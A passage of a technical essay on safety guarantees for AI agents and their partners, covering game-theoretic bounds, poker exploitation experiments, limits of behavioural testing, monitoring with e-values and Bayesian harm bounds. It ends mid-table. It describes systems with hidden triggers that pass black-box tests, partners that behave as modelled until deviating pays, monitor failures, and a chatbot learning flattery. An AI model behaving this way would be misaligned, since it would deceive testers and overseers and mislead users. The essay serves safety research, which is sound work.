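Even if the human always approves, the assistant still asks, tells the truth and leaves the off switch alone. These guarantees matter because they give a more attentive person the chance to intervene, but they do not limit the harm from an approved action. If the human is not vigilant, we know only that the expected value is at least −B, which holds without any theorem.

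An intermediate result is possible if we know how often vigilance fails. Suppose the human is vigilant in all but a share m of encounters and Caution holds. By the same reasoning as for the outside share, the expected value is at least

−B((1 − m)Cε + m).

With Cε = 0.001 and m = 0.02, the bound is about −0.021B. Nearly all of the possible loss comes from the human's lapses, so a better-trained assistant would hardly improve the bound. As the fatal Tesla crash suggests, m may also grow over time, because people who have approved many harmless proposals may stop reading them.

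Nayebi's guarantee of net benefit over several rounds is not useful, even with a perfectly vigilant human. The error it allows is proportional to g − B, where g is the lowest expected value of the task in any round without a failure and B is the highest value possible. Nayebi notes that the condition is non-vacuous only if g is at least B, but g cannot exceed B, so the allowed error is never above zero. The problem comes from comparing the assistant with a shutdown that might itself be worth B in every round. If the designer can show that shutting down is worth exactly zero, the same proof shows that the assistant is beneficial on balance as long as the probability of a failure over all rounds is below g/(B + g).

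## Combining a guarantee for modelled partners with a minimum for all others

In the one-lane aisle, the designer could make the rule against admitting two robots at once unconditional, so that it held however the robots behaved. Game theorists have applied a similar idea to an agent's payoff. The agent aims for nearly the best possible payoff with the partners its designer expected, and secures a lower minimum payoff with all others.

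### A target class and a minimum

Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, set out such a guarantee for two players who repeat the same game many times. The designer chooses a target class of opponents and a small acceptable shortfall, e. After enough rounds, the agent's average payoff must, with high probability, satisfy

opponent in the target class: average payoff ≥ best possible payoff with that opponent − e

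any opponent: average payoff ≥ maximin value − e.

The *maximin value* is the highest expected payoff the agent can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Another requirement applies when the agent plays a copy of itself.

Powers and Shoham's algorithm targets opponents who choose their actions with the same probabilities in every round. It first explores, then plays the best response if the opponent seems to behave this way. Whenever its recent average payoff falls too far below the maximin value, it switches to a policy that secures this value. The number of rounds needed grows with 1/e³, where e is the shortfall, so halving e takes eight times as many rounds.

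Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, extend the guarantee to more than two players. They also explain why it must allow for the agent's early mistakes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent might cooperate at first and then defect forever once the agent defects, while another might do so once the agent cooperates. The agent cannot tell them apart before its first move, and either move makes one of them defect forever. The guarantee therefore only requires the best result still possible after an initial period of experiments.

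The minimum in a safety certificate has to hold from the first encounter. If a warehouse vehicle hits someone in its first week, thousands of later encounters without incident may restore its average performance, but they do not undo the injury.

### The price of a better result

Rock-paper-scissors shows what an agent risks when it tries to earn more than the minimum. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, use it to test agents that predict their opponents. The agent's payoffs are:

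| Agent's move | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that plays each move a third of the time gets 0 on average against every opponent. No policy can secure more, so the maximin value, v, is 0. The *exploitability* of a policy π is how far its worst expected payoff falls below this value:

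exploitability(π) = v − min_β U(π, β).

U is still the agent's expected payoff, but β now ranges over every possible opponent, whereas Villin and colleagues took the minimum over a set of training partners. An agent that always plays paper has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always plays scissors wins every round.

Suppose a model predicts that the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper then earns an average of 0.25 points per round if the model is right, but may lose 1 point per round if the model is wrong.

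A *restricted Nash response* is a compromise between trusting the model and ignoring it. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, give the example of a new version of a known poker program that probably plays 75 percent of hands as the old one did. The agent prepares for an opponent who follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays freely. In a *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a free opponent does whatever hurts the agent most. The agent therefore maximises

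p U(π, model) + (1 − p) min_β U(π, β).

For the rock-paper-scissors model, this gives three different policies:

| Trust in the model, p | Rock, paper, scissors | Payoff if the model is right | Worst expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.167 | −0.333 |
| Above 8/9 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

With p = 0.75, the agent gets two thirds of the possible gain at a third of the risk. A cruder compromise is to play paper in a third of the rounds and choose at random in the others. It has the same worst expected payoff, −0.333, but earns only 0.083 if the model is right. Johanson and colleagues prove that no policy can earn more against the model than a restricted Nash response without being more exploitable.

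In tests on two-player Texas hold'em poker, a best response to one weak program won 2,170 thousandths of a bet per hand from it but lost between 305 and 701 to each of seven other programs. The restricted Nash response won only 582 from the weak program, but its worst result against the others was a loss of 45.

However, the same p can produce very different exploitabilities in different games and with different models, so p is not a safety limit and the designer has to calculate the exploitability separately. Johanson and colleagues could do this only in a simplified version of poker, and the figure for the full game may be different.

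Raising p also does not always increase profit. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) built models from recorded games. With fewer than 100,000 games, raising p made the agent easier to exploit and less successful against the real opponent. They therefore let p vary between situations, trusting the model more where they had more data.

### Spending what the opponent has lost

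An agent can also adjust its risk during a match. McCracken and Bowling limit how exploitable the agent's strategy can be in each round. The limit rises when the agent's expected payoff in the previous round was above the maximin value and falls when it was below. They also add 1/t points to the limit in round t so that the agent can keep taking some risk. In rock-paper-scissors, its total expected loss over 1,000 rounds is then at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5 points. When McCracken and Bowling added this rule to 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, 15 scored significantly better and none scored significantly worse.

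Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm later developed a stricter form of *safe opponent exploitation*, in which the agent risks only what its opponent has already given away. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe such "gifts" as play that lowers the opponent's payoff against a policy that secures the maximin value. Folding the best possible hand in poker is an example. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because the random policy gets 0 whatever the opponent does. In that game, an agent cannot try to profit from a model of its opponent without risking a loss.

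In large games, the agent's cautious policy is only approximate, so Jeary and Turrini replace the maximin value with the worst expected payoff of the policy the agent starts with. This minimum is usable but lower than the maximin value.

### Checking each policy before the agent plays it

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, require a policy to pass the worst-case calculation before the agent can play it. Their main test is Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. The agent begins with a policy close to a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can gain by being the only one to change policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy also secures the maximin value. During a match of 800 hands, the agent stops six times to consider changing its policy.

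The method first looks for deviations in the opponent's play. It sorts the opponent's decisions into 12 groups by cards, betting round and whether the opponent faces a raise. For each action in each group, it calculates a confidence interval that stays valid however often the agent looks at the data. It reports a deviation only if the whole interval is more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. For example, if a player at equilibrium would fold 20 percent of the time and the opponent's interval runs from 35 to 55 percent, the method records an excess of 15 points, the smallest the interval allows.

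The agent then computes a candidate policy as a restricted response to an opponent model, which is the equilibrium policy shifted by the recorded excesses. Here p applies at every decision instead of once per hand. Its possible values run from 0, which gives the equilibrium policy, to 0.9.

The agent then sets the model aside and calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against the complete candidate policy:

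B = opponent's highest expected winnings − opponent's winnings at equilibrium.

This calculation covers every possible course of the game. The agent may play the candidate only if B is within a budget set by the user, which was 0.15 chips per hand in the main experiment. If the candidate fails, the agent tries a lower p, down to the equilibrium policy if necessary. If it passes, the agent may try up to two higher values, checking each one separately. The agent plays the policy that passed without changing it.

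The guarantee follows directly. No opponent can win more than B above the equilibrium amount, and the opponent's gain is the agent's loss, so

agent's expected payoff ≥ v − B ≥ v − 0.15.

The minimum covers an opponent who knows the agent's policy and adapts to it. The equilibrium winnings are a close approximation, so any error in them adds to the possible loss.

A wrong opponent model can therefore reduce the agent's profit, but it cannot make the agent exceed its exploitability budget. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the model might predict that the opponent favours rock when it really favours scissors. The policy that plays paper two thirds of the time would then lose money. But that policy's exploitability is 0.333 regardless of the model, so an agent with a budget of 0.15 would never play it. The agent might therefore miss an opportunity when the model is right.

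### What the agent gained and risked

Li and Huang compared methods against 24 scripted opponents, with ten matches each. Half of the opponents made one or two glaring mistakes, and the others deviated slightly from equilibrium at every decision. The gains in the table are expected winnings per hand above the equilibrium value, averaged over the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Average gain (chips per hand) | Highest exploitability of any policy played |
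|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium policy | 0 | 0 |
| Binary gate | 0.034 | no certificate |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response with the budget check | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Simple mixture | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Best response to the true opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The binary gate plays the equilibrium policy until a series of trial hands has proved that exploiting a suspected weakness is profitable, then switches to a full best response. It often never reached a decision and kept losing money on trial hands, so it lost on average to three opponents. The simple mixture plays a best response to the model in half of the hands and the equilibrium policy in the rest. It earned slightly more than the checked agent, but its worst policy exceeded the budget almost fourteenfold. A best response to a slightly wrong model can be highly exploitable, and playing it in half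 of the hands still leaves half of that exploitability.

The fixed p, which is the more informative comparison, earned nearly as much as the checked agent and also stayed within the budget, but nothing enforced that limit. In a smaller test with six of the opponents, a fixed p of 0.7 led to an exploitability of 0.248. In this experiment, the check mainly provided assurance rather than extra profit.

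Li and Huang then audited 36,000 hands across Leduc hold'em, a larger version of Leduc and a dice game, using opponents designed to cause trouble. One computed a perfect response whenever the agent changed its policy. Another pretended to have a weakness, waited for the agent to exploit it and then counterattacked. The agent's expected loss never exceeded the certified limit by more than the permitted numerical error of 0.005 chips. In the hardest Leduc match, the largest expected loss was 0.0633 chips per hand, exactly equal to the certified limit. The same system without a budget lost an average of 1.79 chips per hand.

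Because the limit follows from a proof, the audit mainly tests the software. It does not show that the actual winnings stayed within the limit, since the researchers compared expected values, which leave out the luck of the cards.

The method often earned nothing because it needed more evidence before it would act. With slightly different detection settings, it acted against only one of the 12 opponents with small deviations in 800-hand matches, and against seven in 5,000-hand matches. In the larger poker game, three opponents made mistakes that a perfect response could have exploited for about 1.3 chips per hand, but in a situation so rare that the agent never confirmed them. It kept playing the equilibrium policy, so here too it only missed potential profit.

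### From poker to the warehouse

Such a check would give the warehouse operator the missing limit h on the risk with partners outside the class. Suppose the most cautious policy keeps the probability of contact at or below 0.004 with every possible partner, and the operator allows an extra 0.005 for faster deliveries. Any policy that passes the check then has h ≤ 0.009, which is below the tolerated risk of 0.01, so the share of partners outside the class no longer matters.

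The designer calculates what the worst possible partner could do. This doesn't require knowing what real partners want or assuming that workers are hostile to the vehicle.

But "every possible partner" means every partner who uses only the moves included in the calculation. A poker opponent can only fold, check, call or raise. In a warehouse, the designer would have to list everything that people can physically do, including riding a bicycle and jumping down from a shelf. The certificate would then depend on this list instead of on how people usually behave. If the list includes running at the vehicle from behind a rack, perhaps no policy can keep the risk at 0.004.

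The games in the experiments are also tiny. Leduc hold'em has 288 decision situations, and the check took about three milliseconds. By contrast, the version of Texas hold'em that Johanson and colleagues used has nearly 10¹⁸ game states. Li and Huang leave larger games to future work. Checking them would require reliable upper limits on what a perfect opponent can win, but training a strong attacker, as in the research on KataGo, gives only a lower limit.

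An expected payoff can also hide harm when it combines harm with other outcomes. Suppose a delivery earns 1 point and a contact loses 100. A vehicle that always delivers but hits someone in 0.9 percent of encounters has an expected payoff of 0.1, the same as a vehicle that delivers a tenth of the time and never hits anyone. If the score counts only contacts, with a penalty of 1 for each, the expected penalty is the probability of contact, and the guarantee is what a safety certificate needs. A designer should therefore set a separate limit for harm rather than include it in a total score.

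### Partners with goals of their own

Most partners are neither enemies nor perfect teammates. In games that are not zero-sum, an equilibrium policy may no longer secure the maximin value. Ganzfried (2022) illustrates this in *Safe Equilibrium* with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for a one-lane bridge. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 1. If both go straight, each loses 10.

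A driver who always swerves never loses more than 1 point, so the maximin value is −1. At one Nash equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 0.9. If the other driver goes straight, this policy has an expected payoff of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.9, nearly twice the loss from always swerving.

Ganzfried's *safe equilibrium* lies between these two policies. The agent assumes that, with a chosen probability, its partner tries to hurt it, and that otherwise the partner acts in its own interest. The agent then plays the best response to this mixture. In Chicken, going straight is better than swerving only if the other driver goes straight with probability below 0.1. An agent that assumes a hostile partner with probability above 0.1 should therefore always swerve. Below 0.1, swerving with probability 0.9 is still a safe equilibrium policy. In a game where a guard chooses which of three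 sites to defend, the guard's policy is neither the equilibrium policy nor the maximin one when the assumed probability of hostility is between 0.314 and 0.569.

Ganzfried proves that a safe equilibrium always exists, but finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows a fast general method. A safe equilibrium also does not certify a minimum, because the agent may do worse than the maximin value if the assumed probability of hostility is too low. That probability is much like the outside share s, and an operator would still need evidence for it or a separate worst-case check of the resulting policy.

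Other work makes assumptions about partners' goals. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, consider an agent that does not know its opponent's goals but has a list of possible ones. They show how to obtain nearly the best guaranteed payoff over this list. The guarantee assumes the opponent pursues one of the listed goals and responds optimally to the agent's algorithm, so it is a minimum over a partner class and does not cover a partner who acts carelessly or out of spite.

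Partners who know an agent's guaranteed minimum can exploit it. Powers and colleagues use a version of Chicken in which the agent can secure 1 point by yielding. An opponent who knows that the agent will protect this minimum can always go straight and get 4 points, leaving the agent with only 1. Similarly, warehouse workers might step in front of a vehicle because they know it always brakes. They may stay safe while the vehicle delivers very little.

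In cooperative tasks, the guaranteed minimum may be far below what the partners could achieve together. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each player can guarantee itself only 0.3 points per round (its maximin value), but both can average more than 0.9 by taking turns. The paper's algorithm reaches such results with a copy of itself and falls back on the maximin value with other partners. The kind of partner has to be specified in advance.

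Sometimes the minimum does not constrain the agent. Suppose two robots must lift a pallet together and either can refuse. If the partner refuses, the agent's payoff is 0 whatever it does. The maximin value is then 0, and if no outcome is worse than a refusal, every policy secures it. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, point out that a limit on losses below the minimum rules out nothing when a partner has such a "punishing move". The agent would then play the best response to its model, however unreliable the model was.

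Their own method also considers a partner who pursues its own interests. The agent chooses the policy that does best against a weighted mixture of this partner and the predicted one, while keeping a limit on the worst case. The mixture can favour one policy over another even when the worst case is the same for all, because a partner that benefits from a lifted pallet has little reason to refuse.

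A safety certificate can avoid part of the problem by defining its minimum in terms of harm instead of success. If the partner refuses to lift, the pallet stays on the floor and nobody gets hurt. But if the partner lets go halfway through the lift, the agent may be unable to stop the pallet from falling on someone. The agent can then secure a useful minimum only by not starting the lift with a partner that might let go.

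## What observing a partner can and cannot establish

Before two robots lift a pallet together, the operator of one wants to know whether the other might let go halfway. The operator can study the other robot's past behavior, and the operator's own robot can watch its partner during the lift. Both kinds of evidence work well for situations that have arisen often, but much less well for a new situation or one that the partner has a reason to wait for.

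### Predicting an AI system from its past decisions

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives how far an AI system's past decisions determine what it will do in a new environment. The assumptions favour the observers. The system acts as if it had a causal model of its environment and always chooses what this model predicts to be best on average. It correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where observers watched it, and the observers have unlimited data. Even then, several causal models may fit the data equally well but imply different decisions in a new environment.

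In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the data, 40 percent of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. All of them do well with A, and half do well with B. The system then moves to patients who all take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at this level. Nobody has seen how the other 60 percent respond at that level, so the system's model may predict any success rate from 40 to 100 percent for A and from 20 to 80 percent for B. The predicted advantage of A could be anything from 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the observers can't tell which treatment the system will choose.

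The range is much narrower if the new situation was already common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 percent of patients had this level of blood pressure. With A, 80 percent of all patients had this level and did well, and with B, 60 percent. The predicted success rates are 80 to 85 percent for A and 60 to 65 percent for B. A's advantage is therefore between 15 and 25 percentage points, so the system will choose A. The width of the range for A's advantage is twice the share of patients whose response at this level nobody has seen.

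An operator could use such a result to exclude a dangerous decision from the partner class, but weaker assumptions widen the range. If the system's beliefs may differ from the observed frequencies by a total variation distance of 0.1, the range in the paper's example widens from [−0.4, 0.8] to [−0.55, 0.88]. If the system learns only that something affecting blood pressure has changed, but not how, past behaviour rules out nothing, and the range is [−1, 1]. Records from several environments can narrow the range.

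Bellot and colleagues also warn that their bounds may be unreliable where feedback is important. This seriously limits how far the bounds apply to two robots lifting a pallet, because each robot continually responds to the other.

### Tests that never meet the trigger

Suppose the other robot grips reliably unless the pallet has a black plastic wrapping, which its sensor cannot see. If one test pallet in 10,000 has this wrapping, the probability that 1,000 independent tests include none is

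(1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 0.90.

Nine times out of ten, the test results will therefore be the same as for a robot without the fault. The operator needs to run about 30,000 tests to have a 95 percent chance of encountering the wrapping at least once.

A fault that stays this rare would hardly matter, because it could add at most 0.0001 to the risk per encounter, a hundredth of the tolerated 0.01. It becomes dangerous if the condition that triggers it becomes common after testing, for example when a new customer wraps every pallet in black. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the similar example of a self-driving car that was tested on few snowy roads and then sold to someone in a snowy region.

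The paper derives how badly such tests can mislead. Let a be the probability of the trigger in a test, b its probability in use, m the number of tests and L the difference in average loss with and without the trigger. For any method of estimating the risk in use from the tests, there is a case in which the average error is at least

(bL/4)(1 − a)^m.

The proof compares a safe system with one that fails when the trigger occurs. Their risks in use differ by at least bL, but their test results are identical unless a test includes the trigger, so any estimate must be far from the truth for at least one of them. If black wrapping appears in 10 percent of real encounters and always causes harm, 1,000 tests leave an average error of at least 0.023 in one of the two cases, which is more than twice the tolerated risk.

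Choosing each test based on earlier results does not help a tester if nothing indicates where the trigger is. Srivastava proves this for triggers scattered at random among the possible inputs, where 1,000 tests have at most a 10 percent chance of finding one. The proven error in this case is only about 0.00002, because a randomly placed trigger is as rare in use as in testing.

The gap widens again if somebody knows the trigger and can produce it at will. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Srivastava constructs a system that fails in every real encounter, although a tester without the secret key has almost no chance of finding the fault. Ordinary faults are usually easier to find, because an engineer who knows how the sensor works would think to try dark pallets.

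Testers with access to a system's internals could use a probe to detect the trigger condition there. Under Srivastava's formula, estimating the risk to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence takes nearly a million samples from real use, even with a perfect probe. Averaging the observed losses directly takes only about 18,000 such samples, by the same kind of calculation. A probe would be more useful as an alarm that detects the condition before harm occurs. However, a robot's operator can seldom inspect the internals of another company's robot, and nobody can inspect a human worker in this way.

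### Widening predictions when a person does something unexpected

During an encounter, the agent can at least check whether its model fits the partner in front of it. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple way to do this. Their robot assumes that a person usually chooses actions that serve a known goal:

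Pr(action) is proportional to e^(βQ).

Q measures how well the action serves the goal. If β is zero, the person chooses at random among the modelled actions, and if it is large, the person almost always takes the best one. Researchers had usually interpreted β as the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues instead treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model, because a person who seems irrational may just be avoiding something the robot does not know about.

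The robot considers about ten values of β and updates their probabilities after each observed action. A simplified case has two values, 10 and 0.05, and two actions, a step towards the goal (Q = 0) and a step sideways (Q = −1). A step towards the goal is about twice as likely under the high value, while a sideways step is over 10,000 times as likely under the low one. If the robot starts with both values equally probable and sees ten steps towards the goal, a single sideways step then makes the low value 13 times as probable as the high one. The predicted positions then spread out, and the robot keeps further away.

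The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone did not know about, the adaptive method usually kept the drone farther from them than methods with a fixed β of 0.05 or 10, and the drone reached its goal sooner. When people headed for an unknown destination, the distances were similar but the adaptive method was several seconds faster. The recorded people could not react to the drone, which matches the paper's assumption that people don't.

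Even the widest prediction includes only the modelled actions. The drone's model had people standing still or walking at about 1 metre per second, so it did not cover someone who ran. The method also uses the risk at the most dangerous moment as its estimate for the whole flight. If there were 100 moments, each with an independent risk of 1 percent, the method would estimate 1 percent when the total was about 63 percent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is optimistic, but argue that a person's positions at successive moments are closely related and that the drone constantly revises its plan.

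The later conformal methods closed some of these gaps because they cover a whole encounter and can allow for people who react to the agent.

### Tests that stay valid at every step

A monitor that checks for unusual behaviour at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. An ordinary statistical test guarantees its error rate only for a sample size chosen in advance, so the guarantee fails if monitoring stops at the first alarming result. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) recommends *e-values* for this reason. An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the assumption under test is true, and it remains valid even if the decision to stop depends on the data.

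The monitor can build such a measure by dividing the probability of the observed actions under a suspected behaviour by their probability under the model. Suppose the modelled worker stops for the vehicle with probability 0.9, and the monitor looks for workers who stop only half the time. The ratio, M, starts at 1. Each time the worker stops, the monitor multiplies M by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Each time the worker walks on, it multiplies M by 0.5/0.1 = 5.

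If the worker is as modelled, the average factor is 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 5 = 1. M then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, where no rule for when to stop gives a profit on average. A result called *Ville's inequality* follows:

Pr(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

The chance of a false alarm at M = 100 is therefore at most 1 percent, however long the monitor runs. Three failures to stop in a row would trigger the alarm, since 5³ = 125. If the monitor restarts with each encounter, the 1 percent limit applies to each encounter separately, so 1,000 encounters a day could produce up to ten false alarms.

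If a worker actually stops only half the time, the logarithm of M grows by an average of 0.51 per observation, so reaching ln 100, or 4.6, takes at least nine observations on average. The growth rate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and modelled behaviour, so small deviations take much longer to detect. The worker from the earlier example stops with probability 0.89 instead of 0.90. For a monitor that records only whether the worker stops, the divergence is 0.00054 nats per step. Detection would take about 8,500 steps, or 85 encounters, even if the monitor looked for exactly this deviation. Li and Huang's poker agent also had difficulty confirming small or rare mistakes.

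*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to language-model agents. A separate model scores each action, and the monitor compares how likely the scores so far are in successful and failed runs. The researchers have to learn this likelihood ratio from data, so they also set the alarm threshold from recorded successful runs. A false-alarm limit of 5 percent requires at least 59 such runs for 95 percent confidence. Across six datasets and three agents, the method detected failed runs better than the alternatives they tested.

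By default, the guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that users can swap the two hypotheses to limit missed failures instead, which would suit a safety monitor better. But if failed and successful runs have the same pattern of scores, no test based on those scores can do better than guessing.

### Harm before the alarm

A monitor needs time to detect a deviation, and harm can occur while it is still collecting evidence. Suppose a partner behaves as modelled at first and then begins to deviate. From then on, the probability of harm at each step is at most q, and k steps pass before the agent has detected the deviation and reached a safe state. All k steps pass without harm with probability at least (1 − q)^k. The risk therefore satisfies

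R ≤ δ + 1 − (1 − q)^k,

which is never more than δ + kq. If the delay varies, k can be its average in this simpler bound.

| Risk of harm per step after the deviation (q) | Added risk for k = 1 | Added risk for k = 10 | Added risk for k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.010 | 0.049 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.096 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

The warehouse vehicle can accept an added risk of 0.009. For q = 0.001, this allows a delay of nine steps. The monitor in the example would use all nine on average before the vehicle began to brake. For q = 0.01, even one step adds too much risk if every partner deviates. If only some do, the risk added during the delay serves as h, the limit on harm from outsiders. With q = 0.01 and k = 10, h is about 0.1, and the operator can accept an outside share of about 9 percent.

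These figures assume that the agent has a safe state to go to. A robot that lets go of a half-lifted pallet may cause the accident it is trying to avoid, and a vehicle that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind. Suppose the fallback action causes harm with probability f = 0.05. If q = 0.001 and only 15 steps of the encounter remain when the alarm sounds, continuing has a risk of about 0.015, less than a third of the risk of the fallback. False alarms also trigger the fallback with ordinary partners. At a rate of 1 percent per encounter, they add at most 0.0005 to the risk, which is half the certified risk.

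*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports a related problem with monitors on real streams of forecasts. When the researchers replayed the data through detectors designed to limit the rate of false alarms, the detectors sounded an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. In the system studied, the damage came from the response to the alarms. The paper concludes that the available detection methods lack a response that does only limited damage when the alarm is wrong.

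One remedy is to look only for changes that make performance worse, using methods described in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). For the pallet, the designer could also make the fallback gentler by having the robot slowly lower its load instead of letting go. The fallback then needs its own safety certificate, which should hold for partners who are already behaving unexpectedly.

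### Partners who conform until deviating pays

Monitoring also fails with a partner that behaves as modelled until it can gain by deviating. Until then, its actions are exactly what the model predicts, so they give no evidence that it will deviate.

Suppose a purchasing agent deals with a self-interested seller who earns 2 euros on each honest order and expects 100 more orders. Keeping the customer is worth 200 euros to the seller, who gains by taking the money without delivering only if an order is worth more than that. This seller would fill orders of 50 euros honestly, and so would one who never cheats. Even after ten thousand such orders, the operator can't tell from them what the seller would do with an order of 5,000 euros. The large order is a trigger that the tests never included. Here the agent's own operator controls the trigger and can prevent it by capping order size. The cap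 has to fall as the relationship nears its end, because the seller then has less future business to lose.

The operator could also test the seller with a few large orders, insured against loss. This provides evidence about how the seller handles large orders, but a seller who recognises the test may behave well only until it ends.

### When the true explanation has no prior weight

So far, the monitor has compared the model with one suspected alternative. A Bayesian agent instead considers many theories of its surroundings and gives each a weight, called the *prior* before it has seen any data and the *posterior* afterwards. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use such weights in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* to decide whether an action is safe enough. They reject an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm, because an average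 over the theories could hide a danger that only one predicts.

A theory counts as plausible if its posterior weight is at least a fraction c of the combined weight of all theories at least as probable, including itself. Let w be the prior weight of the true theory and η the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. If

c < ηw,

then with probability at least 1 − η the true theory always remains among the plausible ones. The highest probability of harm that any plausible theory predicts is then an upper bound on the true one. The proof uses the same kind of argument as the fair game. The inverse of the true theory's posterior weight does not rise on average, so the weight has at most a probability η of ever falling below ηw.

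The bound can be very cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested it in a simulation with ten possible actions, where too high a reward caused an explosion that ended the run. There were 1,024 equally weighted descriptions of the rewards, including the true one, so a failure probability of 5 percent requires c below about 0.00005. The safeguard rejected almost every action when c was very small, but when c was close to 1 it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent.

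If the true theory is missing from the list, w is zero and no positive c satisfies the condition. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent observations, the posterior weight then moves to the theories with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. These theories may badly underestimate the danger.

Suppose a vehicle gives equal weight to two theories, that workers fail to stop 10 percent of the time or that they fail 40 percent of the time, and the true rate is 20 percent. Both theories are plausible at first, so the vehicle uses 40 percent as its upper bound and is safe. But the 10 percent theory fits the data better. With c = 0.00005, the 40 percent theory typically drops off the list after about 210 observations. The additional data has then replaced a valid upper bound with one of 10 percent, half the true rate.

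The problem can get worse when an agent's own actions determine what it observes. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn the best-fitting version of a wrong model and then act on it. Their actions produce new data, which may confirm the model. For example, a chatbot that cannot distinguish approval from accuracy may learn to flatter its users, and their approval then seems to show that flattery is right.

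Such an agent can also keep switching between two conclusions about its partners. For example, a vehicle's model might ignore how the vehicle's own speed affects whether workers stop for it. When the vehicle drives slowly, nearly all workers stop, so it concludes that they are careful and speeds up. More workers then fail to stop, so it concludes that they are careless and slows down again. More data will not end this cycle, because no single failure rate fits both speeds.

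Xu and colleagues show how to find every action that such an agent could settle on. Their method starts with all possible actions and repeatedly removes those that no belief learned from the remaining ones could justify. The agent is guaranteed to end up acting safely only if all the surviving actions are safe. But this calculation requires knowing how the environment really behaves, since that determines what the agent will learn.

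### Theories that leave part of the world open

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author introduced in 2020, allows each theory to be a set of probability distributions. One theory could be that workers fail to stop between 10 and 40 percent of the time, in any pattern and for any reason. The real rate of 20 percent now fits the theory without being listed separately. The agent assigns no probabilities within the set and chooses the policy with the best result under the least favourable distribution.

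A theory can therefore be true without describing everything. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes theories that predict only what happens after one recommended action in each situation. For the vehicle, such a theory might predict that braking at 5 metres prevents contact, without predicting what workers do if it brakes later.

The agent may also have to learn which set is right. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among options, each with its own unknown set of distributions. In every round, an adversary picks the distribution from the chosen option's set. The agent's target is the best result it could guarantee if it knew the sets. The paper proves limits on how far the agent can fall short of this target for certain families of sets. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) points out that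 this target is easier to reach than the best result in hindsight, so an agent may reach it and still earn much less than it could have with the partner it met.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a first working version for simple one-step decisions. In one test, the first option gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change at every step. The agent always chooses the second option, which guarantees a reward probability of at least 0.4, even if the first has done better so far. This protects it from a partner who makes an option look attractive and then lowers the reward once the agent chooses it. However, the agent also never benefits when the first option really is better.

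In another experiment, one option gave a reward 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, and the agents had to learn which option was better. In risky worlds, the 70 percent option also carried a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents started with a fixed estimate of how common risky worlds were, while the infra-Bayesian agent prepared for both kinds of world without such an estimate. Regret is relative to an agent that knows the true world.

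| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
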